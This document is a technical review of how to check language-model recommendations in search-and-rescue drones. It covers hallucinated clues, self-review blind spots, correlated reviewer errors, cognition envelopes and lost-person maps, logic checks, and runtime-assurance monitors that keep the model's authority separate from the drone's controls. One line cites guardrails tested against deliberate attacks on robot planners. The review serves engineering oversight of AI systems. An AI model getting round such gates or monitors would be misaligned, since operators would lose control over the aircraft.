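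Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. A model that has misread a picture may not correct the mistake by reasoning for longer. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses in current models, using 2,876 visual questions that people find easy.

Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries, which makes models look somewhat worse than they would on ordinary questions. The results also become outdated quickly. Google reported significant progress over the previous six months in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*.

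### Smoke, darkness, thermal images and hidden objects

Conditions during a search are often worse than in the robot studies. Chakraborty and colleagues mostly used written lists of objects, and Yeke and colleagues selected clear views of indoor scenes. Their results may underestimate hallucination rates for a drone flying at night or over a fire, where the image provides less evidence against the model's priors.

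Smoke can hide an object, but it can also be a clue, like the campfire smoke that the Clue Analysis Pipeline dismissed. Colours are unreliable in the dark, so a caption that confidently matches a dim shape to "blue plaid trousers" is suspect.

A thermal camera records heat instead of visible light. A warm shape may be a person, a deer or a sun-warmed rock, and the image does not record the colour of anyone's clothes. Many thermal cameras display temperatures as artificial colours, which a model could mistake for real ones. If a caption of a thermal image mentions a red jacket, the colour is unsupported, and software can flag the error by looking for colour words.

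When an object is partly hidden, the model has to guess the rest. Cleland-Huang and colleagues describe a drone that is searching for a girl with a red hat and gets a blurry view of something red in a tree. The model concludes that it could be her hat, which is reasonable as long as later stages keep the words "could be". In their simulated mission, the system estimated that a closer look would take ten minutes of a 40-minute flight. It sent a drone, and the object turned out to be irrelevant.

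## Checking a recommendation against outside evidence

A mistaken detour can use up much of a drone's flight, so recommendations are worth checking before the drone acts on them. The easiest check is to have the language model review its own answer. A more independent check compares the answer with evidence the model did not produce, such as a map of how far the missing person could have walked.

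### Why a model can miss its own mistake

In the search for the elderly man, the model's rationale for the broken glasses mentioned a dirt path that the model had apparently invented. If the same model rereads that rationale, the mention of a path makes searching the trail look reasonable. A terrain map would show whether there is a path there.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models overlook errors because they lack the knowledge to spot them. Tsui planted the same error, such as 1 + 1 = 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. The "blind spot" is the share of this ability that disappears when the error is in the model's own text:

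blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after the user's error)

Across 14 open-source models without special training in reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. A model that recovers from 80% of errors in a user's message would recover from about 28% of the same errors in its own answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models were already able to correct many of these errors but didn't do so without the cue. Tsui traces the blind spot to training examples that rarely show anyone correcting a mistake. Training data for reasoning models contains many such corrections, so newer models probably have a smaller blind spot.

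Real mistakes are harder to catch than planted ones. When Tsui presented models' own errors to them as outside text, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) argues for reviewing an answer in a fresh session, where the model no longer treats it as its own. Tsui's figures suggest that this would catch some extra errors but miss most.

### Where a second model helps

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared 37 models as reviewers on nine benchmarks. Their measure, verifier gain, is the percentage of answers the reviewer accepts that are correct minus the percentage of all answers that are correct. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly and 75% of the accepted answers are correct, the gain is 15 percentage points.

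Models gained least from reviewing their own answers and most from reviewing those of a different model family. Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from a separate self-review, apparently because they already check their work while answering. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their answers. Reviewers helped more with logic and mathematics than with factual recall, because a completed sudoku is easier to check than to solve, while checking a fact takes the same knowledge as stating it. Judging whether a mitten belongs to a missing girl is probably closer to factual recall.

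Training a reviewer for the job can help too. In household-robot tests by Singhi and colleagues, the success rate was 65% with no reviewer, 64% with an untrained one, and 71% with one trained on synthetic mistakes. On another benchmark, a trained reviewer with 3 billion parameters raised the success rate of a model with 72 billion from 30% to 38%. To train such a reviewer, a search team would first need many examples of bad search plans.

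Several reviewers that agree provide less evidence than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two answers was better. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The effective number of judges depends on the average correlation between their errors, ρ:

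effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Choosing models from different companies did not help much in this test, although *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had found higher correlations between models from the same developer. Adding weaker open-weight models to the panel provided more independent information, but an 11-model panel of this kind was correct 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models.

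A second model can catch errors, especially if it is trained for the task or differs from the first. But if it receives only the same caption and rationale, it has no new evidence about where the missing person could be.

### The five parts of a cognition envelope

Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues propose a check that brings in new evidence, called a cognition envelope. It sits outside the language model and determines, while the robot is operating, whether a recommendation may go ahead. They define it as five parts, ⟨d, e, M, s, G⟩.

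| Symbol | Part | In the search for the elderly man |
|---|---|---|
| d | The candidate decision | Search Trail-10 |
| e | Outside evidence | His last known point, the time elapsed, his profile, and the terrain |
| M | An outside model that evaluates d using e | A lost-person model and a cost check |
| s | The acceptability signal, s = M(d, e) | How Trail-10 compares with other areas, and how uncertain the map is |
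| G | The gate, a rule that acts on s | Accept the plan, alert a person or reject it |

A separate safety envelope enforces the drone's physical limits. The outside model can take many forms. For a system that recommends cancer treatments, Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues suggest software that compares each recommendation with medical guidelines and databases of drug evidence.

Their own envelope checks only the final plan, not the caption or the relevance rating, because checking every stage would add design work and running time. It would therefore miss the invented dirt path if that path were a plausible place to search. The lost-person model does most of the checking, and a simple rule stops plans that would use too much time or battery.

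### Estimating where the person could be

The lost-person model divides the search region into small square cells and gives each cell two values. The first, reachability (R), measures whether the person could have reached the cell by now. Software finds the quickest route from the last known point to the cell, using walking speeds that depend on the terrain, slope and water, and on the person's age, fitness and exposure to the weather. Cells within range get a high value, and the value falls gradually beyond it because nobody knows the person's exact pace.

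Affinity, A, measures how strongly nearby features tend to attract or guide someone with that profile. The model covers 11 types of feature, including roads, shorelines, woodland edges and buildings. Each feature's influence fades with distance, and the model multiplies the influences together. The probability for a cell is proportional to the product of the two values:

p(c) = R(c) × A(c)

The language model proposes named areas instead of single cells, so the software averages p over the unsearched cells in each area and rescales the averages to add up to 1, which gives each area's score, q. Without the averaging, a huge forest could outrank a short trail just because it has more cells. Sava, Twardy and colleagues (2015) explain in *Evaluating Lost Person Behavior Models* that areas should be compared by probability density because searchers who are equally effective everywhere find people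 soonest by starting where the probability per unit of area is highest. q is therefore a search priority, not the chance that the person is in the area, since a small area can have a high density and still contain little of the total probability.

### Accept, alert or reject

The gate uses three numbers, two of which compare the proposed area with other areas. Percentile rank, r, is the proposed area's position in the ranking, from 1 for the best area to 0 for the worst. The ratio to the best area, ρ, is its score divided by the highest score. Both are needed because an area may rank second out of a hundred and still score far below the best one, or rank fiftieth on a map where all the scores are nearly equal.

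Normalised entropy, H, measures how evenly the scores are spread over the K areas:

H = −(1 / log K) × Σ q log q

It is 0 if one area has the entire score and 1 if all areas are equal.

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose there are five areas, every cell within an area has the same values, and the language model has proposed Trail-10.

| Area | R | A | R × A | Score q | Rank r | Ratio ρ |
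|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail-11 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| Trail-10 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| Stream-3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| Forest-7 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.250 |
| Lake-5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.125 |

These scores give an entropy of 0.88, so the map is quite uncertain. The gate accepts a plan if both the rank and the ratio reach their acceptance thresholds. If the plan fails that test but either number reaches a lower alert threshold, the gate sends it to a person. It rejects everything else. All the thresholds move from strict to loose values as entropy rises:

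threshold = strict value + H × (loose value − strict value)

| Threshold (illustrative) | Strict, H = 0 | Loose, H = 1 | At H = 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept: rank | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Accept: ratio | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Alert: rank | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Alert: ratio | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

Trail-10's rank of 0.75 and ratio of 0.625 pass both acceptance thresholds, so the drone may go. With the strict thresholds, a person would have had to review the plan first.

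### Whether uncertainty should make acceptance easier

There is a reasonable case for loosening the thresholds when the map is nearly flat. The lost-person model then provides little evidence against the language model's recommendation, and searching the tenth-best area is almost as good as searching the best. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues also expect looser alert thresholds to involve people more often when the map is uncertain.

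But the acceptance thresholds loosen at the same time. In the example, the strict thresholds would accept one area, send two to a person and reject two. The loosened thresholds accept two, send two to a person and reject one. The number of reviews stays the same, but one more plan goes ahead without review when the outside evidence is weak.

It would arguably be better to loosen the rank threshold and leave the acceptance ratio unchanged. On a flat map, every area's score is close to the best one, so small differences determine the ranking and a strict rank threshold is arbitrary. The ratio doesn't need loosening, because every area would pass even a strict ratio test. If the ratio stayed at 0.80, Trail-10 would go to a person.

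Entropy also measures only how spread out the map is, not whether it is accurate. If a witness is wrong about where the man was last seen, the map may have a sharp peak in the wrong place and therefore low entropy. The gate would then apply its strictest thresholds to a correct plan.

### Results for nearby and distant clues

Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues tested the gate on staged searches in five US regions, with elapsed times from 10 to 90 minutes. They placed some clues where the missing person could plausibly have been and others far from the last known point. The paper gives the total number of tests as both 350 and 360. The gate produced these results when the map did not yet take the clue into account:

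| Location of the clue | Accepted | Sent to a person | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby | 53% | 43% | 5% |
| Distant | 26% | 30% | 44% |

The gate was clearly stricter with plans based on distant clues. The main obstacles were distance, elapsed time, and barriers such as rivers and cliffs. But these percentages do not measure how many decisions were correct, because a distant clue can be genuine and a nearby plan can be poor. The team also chose the locations using the last known point and the elapsed time, which the lost-person model also uses. The difference between the two rows is therefore good evidence that the software works as designed, but weaker evidence that it would improve a real search. Sending 43% of nearby plans to an operator would also create a lot of work.

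On a server with 26 processors, the check took about 3 seconds for a region of 1 square kilometre and a minute for a region of 66 square kilometres. For a large region, checking a plan can take longer than the 12 seconds the language model pipeline needs to produce it.

### When the clue changes the map

A genuine clue should change the map. If the man dropped his glasses beside a lake, he reached the lake, even if that had seemed unlikely. When the team updated the map with each clue before checking the plan, approvals rose for both nearby and distant clues.

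The update happens only if the language model rates the clue's relevance Medium or higher, so the check is no longer fully independent of the model. Suppose the glasses belong to someone else and lie beside Lake-5. On the original map, Lake-5 ranks last and the gate rejects a search there. The language model then wrongly rates the glasses High, and the update multiplies the lake's value by ten (another illustrative figure), from 0.08 to 0.80. Lake-5 now ranks first with a ratio of 1, so the gate accepts the search under any thresholds, even though the plan and the evidence supporting it both come from the same wrong rating.

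If engineers left the map unchanged, the gate would tend to reject the most informative clues, those that turn up where nobody expected them. In the staged tests, the language model let through none of the irrelevant clues, so such errors may be rare, but there were only ten of these clues. Engineers could keep the check more independent of the language model by running the gate on both the original and updated maps. If a plan passes only on the updated map, its approval depends on the language model's rating, and a person could confirm the clue before the drone leaves.

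Even then, the check would share some evidence with the recommendation. The language model chooses from areas on the same terrain map that the lost-person model uses, so if the map omits a footbridge, both models will treat the river as a barrier. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues acknowledge that overlapping evidence can introduce confirmation bias. They also did not compare the envelope with self-review, so its advantage remains a hypothesis.

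### Comparing predictions with past incidents

Records of past searches offer evidence that does not depend on the current clue. *Post-Hoc Knowledge Grounding for Verifiable Multi-Agent Search and Rescue Decision Support* (Tan, Kurfess and colleagues, 2026) describes a check built from about 12,000 cases in Robert Koester's International Search and Rescue Incident Database. The check covers predictions about the type of terrain where searchers will find the person and about the person's condition.

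For each prediction, the software looks up how often it came true for similar people, if the records contain at least 30 such cases. It then checks whether that rate is below 0.15 (a low-probability anomaly) and whether the language model's stated confidence exceeds the rate by more than 0.40 (an overconfidence anomaly). Finally, it accepts the prediction, flags it for review, marks it as a "candidate" (plausible but uncertain) or rejects it.

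Tan and colleagues tested several methods on 100 scenarios with known outcomes, each with two predictions, and repeated the test five times.

| Method | Accepted claims that were right | Share of claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 51.6% | 100% |
| Stated confidence of at least 0.85 | 52.3% | 51.8% |
| Stated confidence of at least 0.90 | 53.9% | 25.5% |
| Self-consistency | 51.1% | 96.6% |
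| Historical rate of at least 0.50 | 63.0% | 70.7% |
| Historical rates without anomaly checks | 65.3% | 54.5% |
| Full method | 71.0% | 46.3% |

Stated confidence hardly helped because nearly all the figures fell between 0.75 and 0.95, whether or not the prediction was right. Self-consistency, which accepts an answer if repeated attempts agree, did no better, but Tan and colleagues only simulated it, using stated confidence as a stand-in for agreement between attempts. The result is therefore little evidence about real repeated sampling. They also simulated the outputs of the agents that made the predictions, so although the results show that historical rates can filter this kind of prediction, a live system might produce different errors.

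Even with the full method, 29% of accepted claims were wrong. The rejections were less reliable, since only 58.8% of rejected claims were wrong, compared with 48.4% of all claims. The published rates also imply that rejected claims were right more often (41%) than claims in the two middle categories, which the software left for people to consider (about a third).

### A prediction about a dementia patient

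One of the paper's examples may help explain the weak rejections. A 72-year-old with dementia was missing from a rural care facility, and the terrain agent predicted mountainous terrain with a stated confidence of 0.85. In 1,247 past dementia cases, searchers had found only 8% of people in such terrain. That is below the limit of 0.15, so the software calculates how severe the anomaly is:

severity = 1 − 0.08 / 0.15 ≈ 0.47

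Tan and colleagues write that the system flagged the prediction for human review, and searchers later found the patient on flat ground. However, the algorithm printed in the paper appears to return "candidate". The severity of 0.47 is below the 0.70 required for rejection, and the historical rate of 0.08 is below the 0.50 that the text gives for a flag, so only the last category remains.

The order of the tests is a bigger problem. The prediction is also overconfident, because its stated confidence of 0.85 exceeds the historical rate of 0.08 by 0.77, but the printed algorithm tests for overconfidence only if the historical rate is at least 0.15. If the rate had been 0.16, the severity would have been (0.85 − 0.16) / 0.40, or about 1.7, and the software would have rejected the prediction. A prediction twice as likely to be right would thus get a harsher result. At a stated confidence of 0.85,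 the software would reject predictions with historical rates from 15% to almost 45%.

The paper's examples do not always follow its stated rules. Two accepted claims have rates of 0.62 and 0.67, although the text requires 0.70, so the software used to produce the results may work differently from the published description. A team that wants to use the method should test the released code on cases like these.

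### The unusual case that is true

Both methods rely on past patterns, so they are biased against a person who behaves unusually. Ty Sauer, an 18-year-old who apparently had a mental illness, crashed his car in Shenandoah National Park and ran into the woods at night. The University of Virginia's *Meet the World's Preeminent Expert in Lost Person Behavior, a Double Hoo* (2022) reports that he went straight through the wilderness instead of following a feature such as a stream, and that searchers found his body on the fourth day. Koester, who helped with the search, explained that people follow streams more often than they travel in straight lines. An affinity model that favours streams and trails would probably have given much of Sauer's route a low score.

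Past patterns are still very useful on average. Sava and colleagues tested probability maps on 376 real searches, on a scale where a random map scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Simple rings based on how far similar people had travelled scored 0.78, meaning that searchers who started with the most likely places would have covered about 11% of the map before reaching the person. Each map was 25 kilometres on a side, so 11% is almost 70 square kilometres. The outermost ring also leaves out 5% of cases by design.

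The patterns may not transfer to a new place either. Doke found that the international database's figures for distance travelled and distance from a trail did not fit lost hikers in Yosemite. *Limitations of ISRID Statistics*, a chapter about the database, notes that the database does not account for local history, terrain analysis or the places where people often take a wrong turn. A ranger who knows that hikers keep missing the same junction has evidence that neither check includes.

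How a model combines its evidence can make this problem better or worse. *Terrain-Aware Thompson Sampling for Multi-Drone Search and Rescue* (2026) describes a map that takes a weighted average of several historical models instead of multiplying factors. Suppose a cell has a reachability of 0.9 and an affinity of 0.05. Multiplying them gives 0.045, which almost removes the cell from the search, while averaging them equally gives 0.475. But averaging would give nearly the same score to a high-affinity cell that the person could not have reached. It seems better to multiply by physical limits and average the evidence about habits.

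Both methods rely mainly on people to handle exceptions. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues send borderline plans to an operator, and Tan and colleagues say that search coordinators must review every recommendation. A person can use information missing from the records, such as a relative's remark that the man always walks uphill. But the gate in the cognition envelope distinguishes alerts from rejections, and it is likely to reject a plan based on very unusual behaviour. Referring plans to an operator protects such cases only if the operator can also see and overrule the gate's rejections.

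### Checking a plan with rules and logic

Some errors in a plan can be detected without statistics. *AeroEval* (2026) describes a validator that detects when an AI-written drone program calls operations the drone's software does not have. Formal logic can also be used to check whether a plan's steps happen in the right order and under the right conditions. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) reports that such a system reduced the execution of unsafe plans from over 92% to below 3% during deliberate attacks.

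In *As You Wish*, Zuzuárregui and Carpin (2026) built a logic check for farm robots' mission plans. One copy of Claude Sonnet 4 turns a farmer's request into a plan. A separate copy, which doesn't receive the plan, turns the same request into a formula in linear temporal logic, a notation for what must happen and in what order. Software generates example missions that satisfy the formula, and GPT-5 judges whether they match the request. The model checker SPIN then checks whether any possible way of running the plan would violate the formula.

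For example, a farmer might ask the robot to take the temperature at the northernmost tree, then measure carbon dioxide if the reading is below 30 °C, or take a thermal picture if it isn't. A plan that could lead to a thermal picture at 25 °C would fail the check, and the first model would have to revise it.

The system attempted each of 14 missions five times and succeeded in 63 of the 70 attempts. Eleven missions worked every time, one worked four times, and two worked twice. The system detected 16 conflicts and resolved 10 of them without help. Zuzuárregui and Carpin found that sharing even trivial information between the two copies introduced bias, so the copies compare only the number of tasks in the mission. Because both copies are the same model, they could still misread a request in the same way. GPT-5 reduces that risk but may share some of their errors, as the leading judges shared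 errors in the study by Hossain and colleagues.

SPIN's part of the check is exact, but it applies only to the symbols in the formula. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (2026) identifies the lack of meaningful symbols for what robots perceive as a basic limit on formal verification. A model checker could prove that a drone will search the trail if the backpack belongs to the hiker, but the vision system and the language model would still have to determine whether it does.

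A plan can also match the request but be unsafe. One farmer asked for a 300-foot row of seeds in a field that measured about 285 by 275 feet, so the robot would have had to leave the field to finish it. The language models had the field's dimensions, yet a mission with a 300-foot row, apparently the same one, passed in all five attempts. The formula described what the farmer wanted but didn't require the robot to stay inside the field.

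## Keeping the robot within physical limits while the model reasons

A boundary check in the farm robot's own software would have stopped it at the edge of the field, whatever the mission plan contained. Drones usually have several such limits, which together form a safety envelope. Cleland-Huang and colleagues list a minimum altitude, a maximum distance from home, areas the drone must stay inside or avoid, and a battery reserve. In their design, the language model's recommendations cannot override these limits.

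### Limits in simple code

The code can be simple because it only compares measurements with fixed numbers. A battery check might be:

flight time left > time to fly home + reserve

Suppose a drone flies at 10 metres per second, keeps a six-minute reserve and is three kilometres from home. The flight back takes five minutes, so the drone must turn around when 11 minutes of flight time remain. If the language model proposes searching a lake one kilometre farther out, the drone needs at least 14 minutes and 20 seconds of flight time before it sets off, plus the time to search. The software has to repeat the check throughout the flight, because headwinds and waiting use up the margin.

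The check also has to be separate from the model. The indoor drone that Ahmmad and colleagues built has a "protective shield" that works through the language model. Software subtracts 10 to 25 centimetres from each distance reading, so walls seem closer than they are, and the model is instructed to move away when a reading falls to 3 centimetres. But the model also sets the drone's velocity, and the paper describes no independent code that would block a bad choice. In about 11 minutes of flight, the drone entered its protective margin 16 times, or once every 43 seconds on average. Ahmmad and colleagues consider this exceptional performance, and entering the margin does not mean hitting a wall. Still, once the drone was inside the margin, a few lines of separate code could have blocked any command to move closer to the wall.

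### Switching to a trusted controller

Runtime assurance applies the same idea to controlling the whole aircraft. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which engineers first used to test new controllers on safety-critical systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes three parts: a high-performance controller with no guarantee of safety, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. On a drone, the high-performance controller might be a neural network that steers between trees, while the safe controller might only be able to stop and hover.

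*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) separates a controller's capability from its authority. The learned controller can propose any manoeuvre, but it controls the vehicle only while the monitor permits it. The simple, safe controller does not need to complete the mission, so engineers can concentrate on proving that it is safe under defined conditions, which is much easier than proving the same for a neural network.

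The monitor must switch early enough for the safe controller to work. For a drone that has to stop, the distance it needs is:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking)

A drone flying at 10 metres per second, with half a second of delay and braking of 4 metres per second squared, needs 17.5 metres to stop. If the monitor that triggers braking had to wait 12 seconds for a language model, the drone would need 132.5 metres, so the monitor has to be fast, conventional code.

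The aviation standard for this arrangement is ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It specifies an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function, which takes over when the monitor detects a problem. Developers can use it instead of proving at the design stage that a complex function is safe, and can then update that function more easily after certification. The assurance components must still be as rigorous as a safety assessment requires. One appendix contains a worked example of a machine-learning autopilot, and another gives an example of timing requirements.

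The 2021 edition of F3269 is still active. ASTM has since revised a companion standard on drone software, *Standard Practice for Ensuring Dependability of Software Used in Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026). F3269 predates most work on language models in drones, but its architecture should still apply because it is designed for complex functions that nobody has proved safe.

### A safe flight to the wrong place

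A drone can stay within all of these limits and still waste a flight. If the language model sends it to search a lake that the missing man never reached, the monitor will not switch controllers, because the drone has not exceeded any limit.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) addresses part of this problem by checking whether a command would still let the vehicle reach its remaining checkpoints, avoid restricted regions and stay within its budget. The paper notes that earlier work concentrates on the safety of the vehicle, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. A similar check on a drone could reject the trip to the lake if the trip would leave too little battery to search the trails. With a full battery, the trip would pass, and rejecting it would require evidence about where the man could be. This is why Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues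 put a cognition envelope inside the safety envelope.

### How far the drone flies while it waits

A slow answer can also be a hazard. In simulation, each of the five language-model stages in CAIRN's reasoning took 30 to 45 seconds with GPT-4o. A drone flying at 10 metres per second would cover 1.5 to 2.25 kilometres before the last stage finished. The later Clue Analysis Pipeline is much faster.

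| System | Time to an answer | Distance covered at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| CAIRN, five language-model stages | 150 to 225 seconds | 1.5 to 2.25 km |
| Clue Analysis Pipeline, average | 12 seconds | 120 m |
| The same pipeline with its outside check | 15 to 72 seconds | 150 to 720 m |

These times are specific to particular models and computers, and newer ones will differ. CAIRN would have taken longer on a live flight, because GPT-4o had described the clue images in advance. The outside check could probably be faster, because software can process the terrain and build the first probability map before any clue is found.

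Hovering until the answer arrives is safe but would take two and a half to nearly four minutes. That is around half of the six minutes that a 40-minute flight allows for investigating sightings, and the object may turn out to be litter. Saving the clue's position and continuing the search is usually better. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues already do this when a clue goes to an operator for review.

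If a drone keeps flying while the model reasons, the distance it may have to fly back depends on its flight path. A drone flying straight down a valley could be 2.25 kilometres away when the answer arrives and need another 225 seconds to return. If it is sweeping an area in parallel lines 500 metres long and 80 metres apart, it will be within about 600 metres of the clue, a minute's flight away, and will have searched ground it had to cover anyway.

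If the drone may have spotted the person, it should stay close enough to keep them in view, as long as its battery allows, because people move. It should also slow down or stop if the unidentified object is in its path.

### A fast alarm and a slower reasoner

Some decisions cannot wait even 12 seconds. For example, a delivery drone may be descending towards its landing pad when another drone lands there. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) handled such cases by combining a fast check with a slow one.

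The fast check only determines whether the scene is unusual. Before the flight, software stores embeddings of scenes that the drone has handled safely. During the flight, it compares the embedding of the current scene, e, with each stored one, eᵢ. The simplest version of the anomaly score is:

score = −max cos(e, eᵢ)

A score near −1 means the drone has encountered something very similar before. If the score is above a threshold, the software raises an alarm and sends a description of the scene to a large language model, which decides whether the anomaly is dangerous and, if so, which fallback to use. Describing the scene and computing its embedding took about 0.05 seconds on the drone's computer, while GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds on average to answer.

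The planner has to keep the fallbacks reachable while the model reasons. In one simulation, a drone could abandon its landing and go to either a parking lot or a field. The planner calculated a route to each and made the routes identical for the first 1.5 seconds, the longest time the team assumed the model would need. After an alarm, the drone slowed down and descended along the shared part of the routes, so it could still reach either place when the model's answer came.

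In all 500 simulated scenarios, the drone reached the place the language model chose. With a planner that prepared fallbacks but did not account for the model's delay, it did so in 23%, and with one that started planning only after detecting the danger, it did so in 15%. These figures do not measure whether the model chose well. In a separate test on written descriptions of unusual situations, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones.

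The guarantee also depends on the answer arriving in time. The 1.5-second figure came from published data on short, conversational queries to GPT-4, but Sinha and colleagues measured 18.9 seconds, more than 12 times as long. At its average speed of 2.5 metres per second, the simulated drone would travel about 4 metres in 1.5 seconds and about 47 metres in 18.9 seconds. A team should therefore measure delays with its own prompts and network, and choose a fallback for the drone to use if no answer comes.

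False alarms also waste time. In the tests on written scenes, the team set the threshold so that about 5% of ordinary observations would exceed it. At 20 checks a second, that would average one false alarm a second. In practice, the false alarms would come in clusters because consecutive images look alike, but a drone over unfamiliar ground could still spend much of its flight in its cautious mode.

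Later work has tried to improve both halves of the design. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues, 2025) compares parts of images directly instead of using a written description. On simulated driving scenes, the best version of the method flagged 44% of the frames containing an anomaly and 17% of those without one, compared with 33% and 3% for GPT-4o. An anomaly usually stays in view for many frames, so missing it in about half of them may be acceptable. The false alarms are a bigger concern. This version often flagged whole ordinary objects, such as a streetlight. A simpler version also flagged patches of vegetation, which a search drone would see for most of its flight.

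Sinha and colleagues chose their fallback sites by hand, which is difficult over a city or forest that nobody has surveyed. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) uses a vision-language model to find places that fit a description such as "empty, horizontal building roofs". The method also identifies areas to avoid and plans a route around them. The model sometimes proposes unsafe places and can take several seconds to answer, so the method still needs a fast controller and a check on the chosen site.

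### One answer for each kind of object

Another way to avoid waiting is to ask the language model about each type of object once and store the answer. *Onboard Lightweight LLM Reasoning for Human-Aware Safe UAV Navigation* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone navigation system that does this. Ten times a second, software finds objects in the camera image and uses depth readings to locate them in three dimensions. When a new label appears, a small language model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, receives the label, a caption of the scene and retrieved safety guidance. It returns only whether the object moves by itself and how large a box around it the drone should avoid.

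The software stores the model's answer for an object and applies it to every later object with the same label. A new query takes about 0.8 seconds, during which the drone's normal controls keep running. If the model's answer is malformed, the software uses a cautious default box. It also keeps an object on the planner's map for three seconds after last detecting it, so a pedestrian who walks behind a parked car does not immediately disappear.

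Cai and colleagues flew a simulated drone through a town 20 times with this system and 20 times with a planner that knew only the shapes of obstacles. With this system, the drone averaged 0.45 collision events per run, compared with 1.35 for the other planner. It also flew 26% farther and made sharper manoeuvres. It crashed in one run rather than three, a difference that could easily be chance.

These flights did not test the language model's live reasoning. The software searched the images only for people, cars and trucks, and the cache already contained verdicts for all three, so no new label could appear. A hand-written table of the same three verdicts would have produced the same results. Some of the improvement may also come from the software's memory of hidden objects, which requires no language model.

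In a simulated landing test of the model, the drone had to land within half a metre of its target and stay at least a metre from any moving person or vehicle. Each figure is the success rate over 50 trials.

| Method | Open field | Town | Forest edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner using shapes only | 34% | 28% | 32% |
| Language model without retrieval | 6% | 12% | 6% |
| Full system | 96% | 74% | 80% |

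Without retrieved guidance, using the small model was worse than using no model, because its false or malformed verdicts disrupted the planner. The full system did far better, but Cai and colleagues did not compare it with an obvious alternative, a fixed rule to stay well away from anything that looks like a person. They leave that comparison and tests on unfamiliar objects to future work.

A stored judgement works best when the answer depends mainly on the type of object. A pedestrian needs extra space on almost any street, but a backpack is relevant to some searches and not others. A search drone would at least have to clear its stored judgements of relevance before each mission. Even within one mission, a single judgement about backpacks would be wrong for either the packs that match the description or those of the wrong colour. Storing judgements also makes mistakes last longer. If the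 model concludes that deer stand still, the drone will give every deer too little room until somebody corrects the entry.

### Finding somewhere to land

Cai and colleagues never let the language model choose a route, partly because small models are poor at geometry. *Drones that Think on their Feet* (Ortiz, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) divides the work similarly for emergency landings. Its simulated drone must land in a city after an alarm, such as a sensor fault or a false GPS signal.

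Conventional software finds flat surfaces in the camera image and cuts out up to five of them. A vision-language model ranks these pictures by how safe they look. Other software uses laser measurements to convert the centre of the chosen picture into a position and flies the drone there. The model examines a close-up before the drone descends. If it rejects the site, the process starts again.

In tests with GPT-5, the drone started from 20 places spread across the simulated city. Fifteen landings were safe, all on open rooftops. Two ended on rooftops crowded with air-conditioning equipment and two on highways. In the remaining run, the drone reached the limit of ten rounds and had to land anyway, just after the model had rejected a clear roof because it mistook pipes for birds.

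The second look was useful because the scene could change during the approach. In one run, the model chose an empty stretch of highway, then cancelled the landing because a car had entered that stretch by the time the drone arrived. But it kept choosing the highway and eventually approved it during a gap in the traffic, although a close-up can't show whether a road will stay empty.

A safety envelope could have prevented both highway landings, since simple code can exclude highways using a map. The drone would then need somewhere else to land, so engineers could store a few surveyed landing sites in advance, as Ortiz and colleagues suggest for cases where the software finds no suitable surface.

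Slowness is a serious weakness of this method. GPT-5 took 25.8 seconds on average to respond, each round requires two responses, and the safe landings took 2.2 rounds on average, so the drone waited almost two minutes for the model, not counting flight time. A drone with a failing motor can't wait that long, though one with a faulty camera may be able to. If a motor is failing, a simple recovery function should take over and land the drone on the nearest stored site, or straight down if none is in reach.

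A faster model would help, but may choose worse landing sites. Gemini 2.5 Flash responded in 3.8 seconds on average. In simpler tests with a clear rooftop and a cluttered one, at least 80% of its runs in each condition ended in a safe landing, compared with all of GPT-5's runs. Smaller models were not always faster. GPT-5-nano took 16.9 seconds, slightly longer than the larger GPT-5-mini.

### On the drone, at the ground station or in the cloud

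Part of the delay depends on where the model runs.

| Location | Main advantage | Main cost | If the drone's radio link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the drone | No transmission delay | Weight, power and memory restrict the size of the model | The model keeps working, but nobody on the ground can correct it |
| Ground station | Room for a larger model | Hills and distance can block the radio | The drone gets no new judgements |
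| Cloud | Access to the largest models | Delays vary, and the ground station usually needs an internet connection | The drone gets no new judgements, and an internet failure has the same effect |

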